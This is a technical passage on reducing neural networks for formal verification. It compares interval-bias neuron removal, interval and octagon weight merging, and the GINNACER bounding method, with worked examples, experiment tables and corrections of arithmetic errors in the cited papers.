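Ladner and Althoff's reduction method starts from the values that neurons can take on a particular input set. Interval propagation gives each neuron s a range [l(s), u(s)]. The method removes the chosen neurons and adds their possible contributions to the biases of the next layer. If the removed neurons form the set B, the new bias of neuron t is the interval

b̂(t) = b(t) + Σ w(s, t) · [l(s), u(s)],

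where s runs over B. The remaining neurons keep their weights. Two 2025 papers use this rule, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*.

In the four-neuron network with x between 0 and 1, the ranges are [0, 1], [0, 1.1], [0, 3] and [0, 3.2]. Removing all four neurons gives the output

[0, 1] + 1.2 · [0, 1.1] − [0, 3] − 0.9 · [0, 3.2] = [−5.88, 2.32].

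This is the same range that interval propagation gives. Removing a whole layer always amounts to interval propagation through that layer, because the next layer receives only the ranges and no information about the input. The range is still much tighter than the one from merging the whole layer into an INN, which is [−12.8, 15.36].

The rule works better on small input sets. The table compares the output ranges for all inputs from 0 to 1 with those for inputs from 0.9 to 1.

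| Method | x from 0 to 1 | x from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [−3.56, 0] | [−3.56, −3.204] |
| INN, groups {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} | [−4.4, 0] | [−4.4, −2.484] |
| Sign and direction, same groups | [−3.88, 0] | [−3.88, −2.952] |
| Computed bounds, all four removed | [−5.88, 2.32] | [−3.792, −2.972] |

On the smaller set, removing all four neurons gives the narrowest range of the three methods. Its error comes from the width of the neurons' ranges, which shrinks with the input set. The INN and the directional bounds also have errors from the weights, and these errors remain even if x is a single number. Removing only h₁ narrows the range on the smaller set further, to [−3.66, −3.104], but leaves three neurons.

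Removing a neuron s adds |w(s, t)| · (u(s) − l(s)) to the width of the bias of t, so the best candidates for merging are neurons with narrow ranges and small outgoing weights. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on the whole input set adds nothing to this width, and a sigmoid neuron whose value stays close to 1 adds almost nothing. Both papers describe the rule as merging neurons with similar ranges, but similarity doesn't affect the result because the formula uses each removed neuron's own weight and range.

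The rule works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, including those whose outputs can be positive or negative, such as tanh and leaky ReLU. But the reduced network is valid only for the input set that produced the ranges. At x = 2, the four-neuron network outputs −7.12, which lies outside [−5.88, 2.32]. A new input set requires new ranges and a new reduced network, though this takes little computation with interval propagation. The INN and the directional networks stay valid for every non-negative input.

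The rule also cuts the link between neurons that receive the same removed value, so their difference no longer cancels, as in interval propagation.

### Faster explanations of image classifiers

Bassan and colleagues use reduced networks to find a set of pixels that guarantees an image's classification as long as those pixels keep their values, even if all the others change by a small amount. The search starts with every pixel in the set and tries to remove them one at a time. Each attempt requires a proof that the classification still can't change, so an image of 784 pixels needs hundreds of proofs.

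The method begins with a network reduced to 10% of its neurons and adds 10% more whenever a counterexample turns out to be spurious. The table shows the average time per image and the average number of pixels left in the set when each search reached a time limit.

| Images | Time, original network | Time, reduced networks | Pixels left, original network | Pixels left, reduced networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
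| Handwritten digits | 207.8 s | 122.0 s | 408.7 of 784 | 204.4 of 784 |
| Small photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 448.7 of 1,024 | 308.2 of 1,024 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502.4 of 1,024 | 230.6 of 1,024 |

The time fell by 41%, 36% and 56%. The time limits for the pixel counts were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Another table in the paper gives 101.7 instead of 230.6 for the traffic signs, probably by mistake, since 101.7 is also the standard deviation of the original network's result.

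The reduced networks helped because individual proofs took less time. For traffic signs, a check took 1.89 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.68 seconds with 90%. But a small network alone was not precise enough. With a fixed 10% of the neurons, the search on handwritten digits still had 507.3 pixels left at the time limit, more than the search on the original network.

These tests suit the rule well because the input sets are tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, pixels could change by at most 0.01 for the digits and traffic signs, and by 0.001 for the photographs. The networks for digits and traffic signs also use sigmoid, which keeps many neurons close to a constant value. For the digits, the reduced networks left only 14% fewer pixels with ReLU, compared with 50% fewer with sigmoid, although the ReLU test had a time limit of 20 seconds instead of 100.

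The paper's introductory example uses a simpler merge, which Bassan and colleagues say is not sound in general. Three neurons have the ranges [3, 5], [3, 5] and [6, 7] and outgoing weights 2, 1 and 1. The simpler merge combines the ranges into [3, 7] and adds the weights, which gives 4 · [3, 7] = [12, 28]. The actual rule multiplies each range by its own weight and adds the results, which gives 2 · [3, 5] + [3, 5] + [6, 7] = [15, 22]. The simpler merge is sound here because no weight is negative. With weights 1 and −1, it would give a contribution of 0 even if the two neurons had different values.

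### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers can contain bugs, so some produce a proof that a simpler program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* extends this to reduced networks by proving separately that the reduced network meets the requirement and that its outputs include those of the original. Checking the inclusion mostly means repeating the interval arithmetic for the biases. The paper describes work in progress and has no experiments yet.

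It also shows why interval biases are easier to handle than interval weights. A solver can treat an interval bias as an additional input that varies within the interval and has a fixed weight of 1, and Marabou can already solve such a network. An interval weight is harder to handle because it multiplies another variable.

The paper's worked example contains an arithmetic error. Removing three hidden neurons gives the output neuron a bias of [−0.55, −0.45], and two neurons with the ranges [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2] remain. The output range is

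−5 · [0.18, 0.22] + [1.4, 2] + [−0.55, −0.45] = [−1.1, −0.9] + [0.85, 1.55] = [−0.25, 0.65].

The paper gives [−0.05, 0.45] because it does not swap the ends of the first interval when multiplying by −5. It later uses [−0.05, 0.45] as the bias of the output neuron instead of [−0.55, −0.45]. With the two remaining neurons, this would give outputs between 0.25 and 1.55. The original network outputs 0.2 when all its inputs are 1, so these bounds would be unsound. The errors are in the example and do not affect the rule.

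### Octagon and polyhedron weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur merge neurons into averages, as the original method does, but their octagon and polyhedron weights preserve relationships between weights that intervals lose.

The gain is visible when a merged neuron has several inputs. For example, if h₁ = ReLU(2x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, both neurons have the value 2. Let a and b be the merged neuron's weights from x₁ and x₂. The original weight pairs are (2, 0) for h₁ and (0, 1) for h₂.

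- Intervals allow any a in [0, 2] and any b in [0, 1], so the merged value a + 2b can reach 4.
- An octagon adds the constraint a + b ≤ 2, which lowers the maximum to 3.
- A polyhedron allows only mixtures of the two pairs. These satisfy a + 2b = 2, so the merged value is exactly 2.

On the four-neuron network, octagons and polyhedra don't tighten the bounds. With the groups {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, each merged neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight. Within each layer, the choice of weight for one group doesn't restrict the choice for the other, so the output range stays at [−4.4, 0]. A constraint linking incoming and outgoing weights could narrow it, but the framework describes each layer's weights separately.

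Like intervals, octagons and polyhedra require only the merges that pick one original neuron from each group, so the number of cases is finite. For two ACAS Xu layers with five groups of ten neurons each, there are 10¹⁰ ways to pick the neurons, and each gives a matrix of 25 weights. Intervals don't require listing them all, because each weight's minimum and maximum can be found separately. Octagons require the extreme sums and differences for 300 pairs of weights, which is still manageable because each pair depends on at most 10,000 combinations of picks. A polyhedron may need constraints on all 25 weights at once, and the number of such constraints can grow very quickly.

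Solving the merged network also becomes harder. The MILP for an INN can use the two endpoints of every weight interval because each weight can reach its endpoint independently. Linked weights can't all vary independently, so the solver would again have to multiply weights by neuron values. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave the effect on verification times to future work.

### Exact bounds at one chosen input

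Manino and colleagues developed GINNACER, which gives bounds that are valid for every input and exact at one chosen input, the centre. It applies to ReLU networks and starts from the identity

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z).

For every neuron that is active at the centre, the method uses the right-hand side. The term z is linear and stays as it is, and the remaining ReLU is inactive at the centre, like those of the other neurons.

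The method then merges only these remaining ReLUs. The lower bound replaces them with 0. The upper bound replaces each group of them with one ReLU, whose incoming weights and bias are the largest in the group. A group is allowed only if this shared ReLU is also inactive at the centre, so both bounds are exact there.

Consider y = h₁ + h₂ with h₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 4), and let the centre be x = 0.5, where both neurons are inactive. The largest weight is 2 and the largest bias is −1, so the shared ReLU is ReLU(2x − 1), and the output lies between 0 and 2 · ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 0.5, both bounds equal the true output of 0. At x = 1, the true output is still 0, but the upper bound is 2. At x = 3, the true output is 4 and the bounds are 0 and 10.

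With its centre at x = 1, GINNACER is exact for all non-negative inputs on the four-neuron network, even with all four neurons in one group. Every neuron is active for positive x, so the linear terms already give −3.56x and the shared ReLU is 0. The method reduces the number of ReLUs, and so the number of cases for a solver. But it keeps a separate linear term for each active neuron, so running the reduced network takes about as much computation as running the original.

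Like the INN and directional rules, GINNACER takes the largest weights and so needs non-negative values. Manino and colleagues handle negative inputs by replacing each input x with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x. This adds two ReLUs per input, or ten for ACAS Xu, but unlike shifting the inputs, it doesn't require a lower bound on them.

GINNACER passes a lower and an upper value for each neuron from layer to layer and combines them with interval arithmetic. The two values are equal at the centre, so the bounds are exact there. Further away, the errors of successive layers add up, and interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between neurons that share an earlier value. The lower bound can also fall below zero, although a ReLU neuron's output is never negative. For example, if h = ReLU(x − 1) is active at the centre, its lower bound is x − 1, which equals −1 at x = 0.

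Manino and colleagues compared GINNACER with the INN rule, the directional rule of Elboher and colleagues, and FastLin, which computes linear bounds for a small region around an input. One test used a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained to reproduce a curve between −10 and 10. All three merging methods reduced the ReLUs to 9 in the first layer and 55 in the second. The INN rule and the directional rule gave very wide bounds over the whole curve. GINNACER's bounds were exact at its centre, x = 2, and valid everywhere else, while FastLin's bounds held only near x = 2.

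In the reported experiments, which included ACAS Xu, GINNACER's bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than those of the INN and directional rules, and comparable to FastLin's. The test setup favours GINNACER because the inputs lay around the centre, where its bounds are exact by design. Repeated pairwise merging may also have widened the INNs' weights.
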